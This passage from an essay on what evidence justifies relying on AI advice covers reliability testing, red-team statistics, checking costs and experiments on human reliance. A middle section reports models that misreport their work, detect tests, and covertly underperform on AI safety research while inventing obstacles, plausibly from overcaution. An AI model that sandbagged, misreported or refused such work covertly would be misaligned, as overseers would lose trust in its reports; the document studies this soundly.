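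The trial found no lasting harm. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. Symptoms of depression and anxiety worsened at similar rates in every group. If advice that so many people follow leaves them no worse off, it is harder to justify requiring more evidence before they rely on it.

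But they were no better off either, so the trial also gives little reason to think that a barrier would deprive people of a large benefit. The trial covered a single short conversation, with a filter that removed harmful replies, and its follow-up of a few weeks was too short to judge a change of career. More importantly, Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being, which helps show whether advice serves people's interests but not whether they still live by their own values. Someone whose direction in life has changed without their noticing might still score well on every questionnaire.

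The argument for leaving people alone is convincing about what users may do, but developers should still find out how their chatbots influence people. Testing the chatbot takes no choice away from the carer. The experiment with the useless adviser also casts doubt on the claim that people are exercising their right to choose whom to listen to, because the adviser influenced participants even though they judged it to be poor.

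### Testing how the adviser behaves

When a decision has no right answer to score, we can still test whether the AI adviser helps the person reach her own answer. To pass, the adviser would have to draw out what she values, tell her what each choice would involve, and leave the decision to her. Lang calls a version of this "co-reasoning". In his version, the adviser points out conflicts between what the user says, what she hopes to become and what she does, and the user and the adviser owe each other reasons. Such an adviser might remind the carer in June of what she said in January and ask what has changed.

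He also thinks the adviser should ask for more justification when a change of values is sudden, large and unexplained. A good friend might do the same. But an adviser that makes people defend a change of mind gives their old values an advantage, and so partly takes sides in the Anchoring Problem. Lang accepts that the old values aren't always better. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that doing so is wrong.

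*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) sent 3,000 simulated messages to 25 models and used another model to mark the replies. In one set of tests, the user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says she will act on the answer. The models consistently left such decisions to the user in early trials, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress.

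Another set tests whether the model respects unusual values. A user might care more about palindromes than money, for example, and the model loses marks if it steers her towards money. Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for users' control over their lives. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. A chatbot could therefore leave the decision to the carer while giving her pension far more weight than she does. The models are old, so their scores matter less than the finding that a model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

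Each of these tests covers a single exchange with an imaginary user. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes following real people over time, starting from a baseline, to see whether repeated help leaves them more or less able to act independently. Such a study would show if a carer who began by asking about her job could no longer answer her brother's messages without help.

A chatbot may also appear to behave well and still fail to protect the user's judgement. The experiments by Landes and colleagues suggest that an adviser's good reasons don't always influence people, and the nine changes of mind about resuscitation show how hard it is to tell whether someone has reflected or simply given in. A better test would measure the chatbot's effect on people directly. Researchers could give one group a chatbot that leans slightly towards staying in work, and another group the same chatbot leaning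 slightly towards leaving. If the two groups made different decisions, the chatbot's leanings would be influencing choices that should depend on the users' values, even if it had politely asked about those values.

Testing conduct suits the part of the carer's question that depends on what she cares about, and it makes sense to test more thoroughly when a decision will shape more of her life. The rest of the question still needs the ordinary standards. If the chatbot tells her that her employer must give her six months' leave, that is a factual claim, and the evidence she needs depends on what she would lose if it were false.

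A test that penalises a chatbot for answering still risks being paternalistic. An exhausted carer who has thought for a year about leaving her job may want to know what the chatbot would do. If it replies with another question about her values, it is withholding something she has a right to ask for. It could instead say that it would leave the job because she has twice said she would regret missing her parent's last years, but that it would advise staying if she cared more about the work than she has let on. She could then reject the answer if the chatbot had misjudged what she cares about.

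## What evidence could show that AI advice is reliable enough?

If a chatbot tells the carer that her employer must give her six months' leave, she can check that answer against her contract and the law, or somebody can test how reliable the chatbot is by asking it many questions about employment law and counting its mistakes. Testing can show that an adviser is rarely wrong, but it becomes very expensive when "rarely" means one time in a million. Even a poor adviser can be safe to use if somebody checks its answers, though this works only for answers that can be checked.

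### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice with probability q on each question, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that it answers n questions without a mistake is (1 − q)^n. If a particular error rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, the clean run rules that rate out at the 95% confidence level. The highest rate it leaves open is the one for which:

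(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper limit on q is about 3/n. After 3,000 questions without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean run needed, 95% confidence | Clean run needed, 99% confidence | Wrong answers a day at that rate, with ten million consultations |
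|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 10 |

A chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day and makes one mistake per million would still give ten wrong answers a day, or 3,650 a year. Showing that a chatbot is that accurate would take 4.6 million answers without a mistake. If a doctor needed five minutes to mark each one, the marking would take over 200 years of full-time work. The chatbot's users would ask that many questions in about 11 hours, but their conversations count as tests only if somebody finds out which answers were wrong.

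Few individual decisions require an error rate as low as one in a million. A patient who will act on advice only if it is more than 98% likely to be right needs an error rate below 2% on questions like hers, and 149 correct answers in a row on such questions would support that at 95% confidence. Rates as low as one in a million matter mainly to developers and regulators, who have to consider the total harm to everyone who asks.

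The 4,603 in the table comes from a case involving a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown software. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a power company that wanted to show that this software would fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. The target was fairly modest because the reactor also had a simple backup system without software. The company had a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies, and everyone accepted that it was possible to tell whether the software had handled each one correctly. Both conditions are much harder to meet with medical or legal advice.

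Like the hospital's test of 20 questions, a test that allows no failures can reject good systems. Software that fails once in 2,000 emergencies has half the target failure rate, but it would have only a 10% chance of handling 4,603 emergencies without a failure. A longer test can allow some failures. One failure in 6,636 trials, or nine in 18,779, supports the same claim as none in 4,603. The better software would pass the 18,779-trial test slightly more than half the time.

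For safety-critical software, regulators usually insist that engineers fix any fault the test reveals and then test again. Littlewood and Wright point out that even software that never improves will eventually pass the same test if it gets enough attempts. They would make the length of the next test depend on when the failure occurred. After a failure on the 1,000th trial, the repaired software would need 5,635 more trials without a failure, but after one on the 4,602nd it would need only 2,033. An AI developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a safety test should face a similar requirement.

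They also warn against treating 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 as if the rate were known to be 1 in 1,000. There is still a 1% chance that the rate is higher, and the calculation does not show how much higher.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before it failed, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough, because the last ones appear so rarely. Using data from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding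 the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same conclusion from a simple rule in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and you know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is 50%. To be equally confident that it will run for a billion hours, you would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing or have very good reasons for trusting it beforehand.

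They looked for such reasons and found that each one helped less than engineers hoped. One is the developer's record, but if all ten earlier products met the standard and nothing else is known, the next one still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Mathematical proofs can show that a program matches a formal description, but that description may not represent the world accurately. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, though in their view not nearly enough for the most demanding requirements.

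Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system handled one input a month and each took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could demonstrate an extremely low failure rate. Chatbots have some of this advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that cheap computing had made much larger tests possible. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing could show, since that depends on the system and the budget. But they thought the main doubt in very large tests would be whether the outputs had been marked correctly.

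Marking errors are a serious problem in tests of AI advice. Suppose an automatic marker wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000. In a test of three million answers, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms, which people would have to search through to find the few real mistakes. If the marker also missed half of the real mistakes, a test that found none would support an upper limit on the error rate twice as high as if the marker caught them all. In the worst case, the marker is another AI model that makes the same error about a drug as the chatbot, and no number of questions will reveal it.

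### Getting more from each test

Testers who know where mistakes are likely can do better than asking questions at random. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how to measure error rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The usual method takes ten million answers to estimate such a rate to within about a tenth of its value. The researchers gave three small models school maths problems with varying names and numbers, and found that a few details caused most of the failures. On a juggling problem, one model made 82% of its mistakes when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

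One testing program learns which versions of a problem tend to cause mistakes, tests those more often, and then corrects for the uneven sampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer answers than random testing. It also found that models with more than 99.9% accuracy could differ by a factor of 2.4 in how often they failed, which ordinary scores didn't show.

This method is promising for questions that fit a template, such as the dose of a drug for a given weight and age. It would be much harder to use for the blood thinner question, because nobody can list all the ways patients might describe their situation. The method also requires finding some failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to measure, and those are the combinations relevant to a very demanding standard.

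In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into giving harmful answers, and developers often cite a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, as evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong that evidence is. Suppose a test uses 520 prompts to judge whether a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result is nearly 14 times as likely from the safer model. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it is only 1.3 times as likely. At 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the result hardly distinguishes the two models.

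A bigger test only moves this boundary. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the safer model if the rate in question is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur therefore thinks existing tests are good enough for common harms, and that developers should stop trying to rule out rare catastrophes by adding prompts.

One skilful attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm, when the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds provides no evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the attack separates safe models from unsafe ones, which developers rarely report.

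### Why a good record may not carry over

All these calculations assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a chatbot has no single error rate, because people ask different questions and need different things from the answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 in 1,000 simple drug questions wrong, but 1 in 20 questions about people who take several drugs. A healthy user might ask the harder kind 1% of the time and get about 1 wrong answer in 670. Someone with five prescriptions might ask it half the time and get about 1 wrong answer in 39. The chatbot is therefore less reliable for the second person, who also has more to lose from a wrong answer.

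Zhao also distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often users will encounter them. A study of nine IBM software products found that about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent fewer failures than fixing one that causes a failure every five years. Many well-known AI tests are collections of hard questions, so they are good at exposing weaknesses, but their percentage scores don't estimate how often a user will get bad advice.

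An AI can give different answers to the same question. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent each prompt to a model 100 times. About 5.5% of the answers were failures, such as complying with a dangerous request, even at the setting meant to make answers most consistent. A model that fails on a prompt 5.5% of the time will pass three tries in a row about 84% of the time, so a test that asks each question only once or a few times can easily miss the failure.

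Updates can also make a model's good record out of date. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled a model's release after finding that it was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but less reliable when it explained what it had done. OpenAI did release the next version, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A user who had learnt to trust the older model's reports would have had no obvious reason to trust the new model's reports less.

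The same version showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, its test results may be a poor guide to how it will behave with users. Kaur adds that more test prompts won't help much in that case, because all the answers will reflect the same decision to behave well.

A model may also do worse work on some subjects without telling anyone. OpenAI reported an example in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its researchers had noticed that when GPT-6 Astra helped with AI safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, the researchers tested this by giving the model pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. They changed only the names, comments and documentation,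 so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable.

The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it didn't. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference. Excluding open refusals still left a gap of 5 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared only when the researchers also excluded every attempt in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

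When GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks, OpenAI found no evidence that it was trying to obstruct the research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who replied that a well-behaved model would just say it didn't want to help. For someone relying on advice, whether the model openly declines matters more than its motive. If it refuses, she can go elsewhere, but she may mistake a poor effort for the best available answer. OpenAI's monitoring system usually missed the underperformance, and researchers noticed it partly because another model quickly finished a project that Astra had been stuck on for days.

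Nobody has shown that models do this with medical or legal questions. But those subjects also raise ethical doubts, and a test on neutral questions wouldn't reveal this behavior. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which is worrying because people are most likely to ask for care when the stakes are high.

Some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees trying out a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests hadn't captured. The company paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and restored limited access. This is a sensible way to gather evidence when the first users can recognise mistakes and limit the damage, but it is harder to justify when they are patients at home.

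### Checking the answer instead

A reliable check can replace most of this evidence. Suppose it costs c to find out for certain whether the advice is right. Someone who checks every answer and follows only the right ones gains pB − c on average, where p is the probability that the advice is right and B is the benefit of following right advice. So the advice is worth having whenever:

p > c/B

If she can check advice cheaply and with certainty, she doesn't need a competent adviser, even when the stakes are high. She never follows wrong advice, so the loss from following it, L, no longer affects how reliable the adviser must be. If B is £100,000 and L is £900,000, she needs an adviser who is right at least 90% of the time when she can't check. If a check costs £300 and always shows whether the advice is right, she can use an adviser who is right only 1% of the time.

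If the check sometimes misses mistakes, L matters again, but less than it does without a check. If wrong advice does 999 times as much harm as right advice does good, the threshold without a check is 0.999. A check that catches all but one in 1,000 wrong answers lowers the threshold to about 0.5, ignoring the time and money spent on checking. The person then needs good evidence that the check is reliable, rather than that the adviser is.

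A mathematical proof that a computer can check is close to ideal evidence. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Checking a proof this way takes little human effort, even when finding it would take years. Mathematicians can accept such a proof from an AI system without judging how good the system is at mathematics. They still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the statement it checked is the theorem they wanted.

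Legal citations are also easy to check. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a database of about 2,300 incidents in which AI had invented material such as court cases. A lawyer can look up a case to see whether it exists and read it to see whether it supports the argument. But if the chatbot has missed an important case, the lawyer can only find that out by doing the research again.

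Checking can use up all the time that AI saves. Suppose a lawyer would spend three hours researching a short brief and two hours writing it. A chatbot produces a draft in a minute, and she spends two hours looking up and reading the cases it cites, so she saves three hours. If she then repeats the research to make sure the chatbot has left nothing out, she saves nothing. Similarly, the woman selling her company saves no time by asking the chatbot first if the accountant who checks its tax advice has to work out the answer from the beginning.

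People could check AI advice less thoroughly if the tool giving it had done well in tests. An ethics opinion from the American Bar Association allows lawyers to review a tool's output less thoroughly when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it. Williams argues that the necessary evidence doesn't exist. The studies he cites found that general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and that specialised legal tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. But each study tested particular tools at one moment, and the methods differ too much for the results to be compared. The studies also don't measure how serious the mistakes were or how easily a lawyer would have noticed them.

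The people who most need free advice are often the least able to check it. Someone representing herself in court may not have the research databases and junior lawyers of a large law firm, but in New York she has the same duties as a lawyer when she signs what she files. Where a judge adopts the state's model rule on AI, the litigant must also make sure that her documents contain no invented cases. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems, so for many the alternative to unchecked advice is no advice. He also criticises guidance that tells legal aid organisations to track the error rates of their own AI tools. It would be cheaper and fairer for someone with money and expertise to test a tool once and publish the results.

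A prognosis is the hardest of these to check. If an AI system tells a patient that she has a 70% chance of living for two more years, she can't look up the answer, and whether she survives won't settle it, because either outcome is compatible with 70%. Even if researchers followed 100 patients who had received that forecast, and each really did have a 70% chance, anywhere from 61 to 79 of them could easily survive. The forecast may also affect the result, for example if a patient who expects to die soon declines treatment.

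A patient can check some of what an AI system's forecast depends on, such as whether the system had the correct scan, but otherwise she has to rely on its record with similar patients. If she is deciding whether to have a harsh treatment, she therefore needs much better evidence about the system than a mathematician needs about one whose proofs a computer can check.

### When there is no answer key

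A prognosis can be checked against the outcome, but for many decisions, including the carer's choice about her job, there may never be a correct answer to compare with the advice. For such cases, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate", which measures how well a recommendation holds up when the question changes.

Suppose a chatbot advises the carer to stay in work. The first tests would repeat the question, then swap the order of the two options or change the wording. If the advice changes, the certificate gives it "no warrant", because nothing relevant has changed. The next tests add details, for example that her parent has dementia or that her employer offers part-time work. If the advice changes at this stage, it has "conditional warrant". The last tests cover broader or related situations. Advice that holds in every version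 of her situation but not in these others has "basic warrant", and advice that holds in all of them has "strong warrant".

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 choices between two options, covering 22 topics. Recommendations with stronger certificates tended to be those people independently agreed on. This was true of all seven models tested, though the link was not statistically significant for one. The certificates also helped to explain agreement after they accounted for the model's stated confidence. In a separate set of 40 questions, experts judged beforehand how widely each recommendation should hold, and certificates were on average stronger where the experts expected them to be.

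The certificate is most useful for exposing bad advice. If the chatbot recommends whichever option the carer mentions first, she should ignore it. A good result is much weaker evidence that the advice is right, because a model can be consistently wrong. A model that always gives too much weight to pensions could earn a strong certificate for telling everyone to stay in work, and popular agreement wouldn't prove that advice right. Strong warrant might even be a bad sign for a decision as personal as hers, since good advice ought to depend on her circumstances. Conditional warrant would probably help her more if the chatbot also told her which details had changed its recommendation.

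Another common idea is to ask several models and trust the answer they agree on. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs built by separate teams may do so, because some questions are harder than others. If one program gets a question wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than it seems, though disagreement is a good reason to look further. Suppose two chatbots, like the one in the earlier example, are each right 98% of the time overall but only 81% of the time on the one in ten questions that are unusual. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 1 question in 2,500. But nearly all the mistakes occur on the unusual questions, so both are wrong on about 1 in 277, even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Kim and colleagues found that taking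 the majority of one model's repeated answers removed random slips but not the mistakes the model made consistently.

The remaining option is to use expert judgement as the answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* for AI safety research proposals, where it may take years to learn whether an idea was good. They asked ten researchers to score proposals, then tested whether AI models could tell which proposal in each of 92 pairs a researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most of the models did no better than chance.

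The researchers themselves agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussing them. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by having pairs of researchers talk through their differences and keeping only the judgements they were strongly confident in. They reached 77% by also requiring a clear gap between the two scores. The test therefore covers cases where experts find the choice relatively easy, and models still did badly on them. Some of the models' errors had little to do with research; for example, changing the order of the proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

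A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both sides, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web. More time might well improve both sides' judgements, but because the experts' answers are used as the answer key, a model with better judgement than the researchers would still lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. Tests like this can show that an adviser falls short of expert opinion, but not that expert opinion is good enough to rely on.

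## Do people check AI advice more carefully when more is at stake?

If people became more careful with AI advice as the stakes rose, there would be less need for anyone else to set a standard of evidence. To test whether they do, researchers have raised the stakes and observed how people respond to right and wrong advice. People usually take longer when more is at stake, but they get much better at rejecting wrong advice only when they can work out the answer themselves.

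### Why higher stakes should make people more careful

Thinking takes effort, so it can be reasonable to accept advice from an adviser who is less accurate than you are. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this in a formula. Suppose a loan officer would be right with probability P_H if she worked through an application herself, and the AI is right with probability P_AI. The work costs her λ, and the difference to her between a right and a wrong decision is S. She does better by accepting the AI's advice when:

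P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/S

Suppose someone would be right 95% of the time after half an hour's work, she values that half hour at £10 (λ), and the AI is right 90% of the time. If the amount at stake (S) is £100, λ/S is 0.1, and she should accept the advice because 0.90 is more than 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. If S is £10,000, λ/S is only 0.001, and she should do the work because 0.90 is less than 0.949.

This predicts that people will defer less as the stakes rise, if they bear the loss themselves and the work improves their answers. If the loan officer would be right only 60% of the time after her half hour of work, she should accept the AI's advice however much is at stake.

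### More time without better judgement

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose invented creatures from pictures presented as X-rays. A creature was ill if it had at least two symptoms from a list. The 24 people in the low-stakes group read that the illness was mild and that they would earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other 28 read that the illness was life-threatening and that they would earn £4.50, but could lose it if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson paid everyone the £4.50 in the end. Participants diagnosed the same 40 pictures twice, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong about 12 of them.

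Because participants had already answered alone, Johnson could calculate two scores: how often they gave up a wrong answer for right advice, and how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who ignores all advice scores 0% and 100%. If higher stakes make people more discerning, at least one score should rise without the other falling. If the first rises and the second falls, people may have become more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

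The raised-stakes group spent longer than the low-stakes group on each diagnosis with AI support but was no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, its members were also more likely to be wrong. The typical participant in the raised-stakes group kept a correct answer 33% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they changed their answer to follow correct advice.

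Extra time also seemed to help only when little was at stake. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a picture were much more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong. In the raised-stakes group, Johnson's estimates imply that taking longer made almost no difference. Johnson suggests that the pictures were complicated enough to make people doubt themselves, and that under pressure they let the AI decide.

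The experiment was small, and the stakes may not have felt very different to the two groups, because the typical participant in each gave the task the highest possible rating for importance. The 90% target may also have discouraged people, since they could not reach it by following an AI that was correct on only 28 of the 40 pictures.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Johnson's participants had to give a diagnosis, but people making real decisions can often decline to act on a guess. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline to answer. The six questions were about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose details that their chatbot nearly always got wrong.

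In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. People with access to AI chose whether to ask it in the first four experiments, but saw its answer automatically in the fifth.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
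|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second | None | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI were also far more confident in the third experiment, which asked about confidence. When no money was at stake, they rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. With money at stake, the ratings were 73.5 and 37.7.

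Money made people with AI a little more careful. In the fourth experiment, with money at stake, they consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and they gave more right answers. In the last two experiments, they also declined more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no sign of this. Money had a much smaller effect than access to AI did.

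Under these payment rules, the action threshold is 0.5, so people should answer only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth experiment, people with AI advice and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got about 76% wrong, for an average loss of 6 cents a question. People without AI lost only about half a cent a question, mostly because declining so often kept their losses down.

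Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Newer models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so someone who had found chatbots good at film trivia could reasonably have trusted this one. The experiments still show that people easily stop saying they don't know, and that a small penalty only weakly restores the habit.

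### When people can work out the answer

Incentives made a much bigger difference in an experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 450 people short reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. About half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learnt immediately whether they had been right.

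Among people who consulted the chatbot, these incentives and feedback raised the rejection rate for wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3% and the acceptance rate for right advice from 87.6% to 92.2%. Since both rates rose, people had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more sceptical.

The results probably differ mainly because people can solve a puzzle by thinking harder, but can't work out the colour of a turtle they don't remember. When Shaw and Nave's participants had no AI, incentives and feedback raised their accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. In the last two film experiments, money made no difference to the accuracy of participants without AI.

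Feedback may have mattered as much as money, but Shaw and Nave did not test them separately. Being marked wrong after following the chatbot gives people a strong reason to stop trusting it. A patient who stops taking her blood thinner on a chatbot's advice gets no such feedback until it may be too late. Even with money and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice more than half the time.

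High stakes often come with a deadline, and time pressure makes people less accurate. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 30-second limit cut the accuracy of people working without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Frequent users of the chatbot also became less accurate, whether its advice was right or wrong.

A study of fake hotel reviews shows how fragile findings about stakes can be. The first version, from October 2024, was titled *Raising the Stakes: Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*. In its two experiments, with 85 and 76 participants, higher stakes helped people use correct advice. But the improvement was tiny, accuracy stayed at around 48% to 49%, and the researchers had rejected about three-quarters of submissions.

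The revised version, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), reports an experiment with 302 people from a different recruitment site. Participants earned 50 cents for each review they judged correctly, and in some rounds they also lost 80 cents for each mistake. The threat of a loss made them spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

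The threat of a loss affected reliance differently depending on how the AI explained its advice. With no explanation, it made people slightly worse at sticking with right answers when the AI was wrong. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people made better use of right advice and were no worse at resisting wrong advice. When ChatGPT had written an explanation, they got worse at both. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure has no consistent benefit. This is more believable than the title of the paper's first version because it rests on a larger sample. It is also plausible for this task, since people spot fake reviews only about 55% of the time and extra effort turns up little useful evidence.

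### Paying people to think for themselves

An employer could reward independent judgement instead of just raising the penalty for mistakes. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, then chose to accept the suggestion or identify the photograph themselves.

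The first group earned 6p for every right answer, however they reached it. The second earned 3p for a right answer and another 3p if they chose to work it out themselves. The third earned 3p for a right answer and another 6p for working it out themselves, but only on photographs where the AI wasn't confident. People accepted the AI's suggestion 50.5% of the time in the first group, 13.0% in the second and 19.9% in the third. Accuracy was similar in all three groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%.

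One reason is that some people collected the bonus by choosing to solve a photograph themselves, then entering the answer the AI had just given them. Some may have agreed with that answer, but several admitted that they had done it for the money. On photographs where the AI was better than people, the second group accepted its advice far less often than the first (29.7% against 73.4%) but was slightly more accurate, which would be surprising if they had really stopped relying on the AI.

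The targeted bonus did help where it was most needed. On photographs where people were better than the AI, accuracy was 57.3% in the third group and 49.9% in the first. However, targeting works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to where it will fail. The bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer photographs.

### Evidence works better than explanations

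People may be more willing to check advice if the means of checking are in front of them. In Warren, Sun and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people judged whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two documents about each claim with a click. Some people also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

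About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, people clicked on links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation changed how much they relied on the verdict, but both made them read less. Without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

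This is a good reason to put the source beside the advice. The carer asking about leave would learn more from the relevant clause of her contract than from a fluent paragraph about it. But the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without the documents, because everyone could open them. Rejecting a verdict was also easy, because participants only had to say that more research was needed, without doing any.

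Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document trustworthy because it contained statistics.

Adding warnings to AI advice or changing the advice itself has had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people difficult logic questions and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. Some were warned to verify the advice, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and some got hints instead of a direct answer.

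These changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including correct advice. Only the plain warning improved the balance between accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice, so higher confidence didn't mean they had checked it well.

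### From small payments to serious decisions

Someone who might have a stroke has much more reason to be careful than someone who might lose 10 cents. She can also do things that these experiments mostly ruled out or didn't record, such as ringing her dentist. The experiments therefore probably understate how careful people are with serious decisions about their health or money, at least when they have time and someone to ask.

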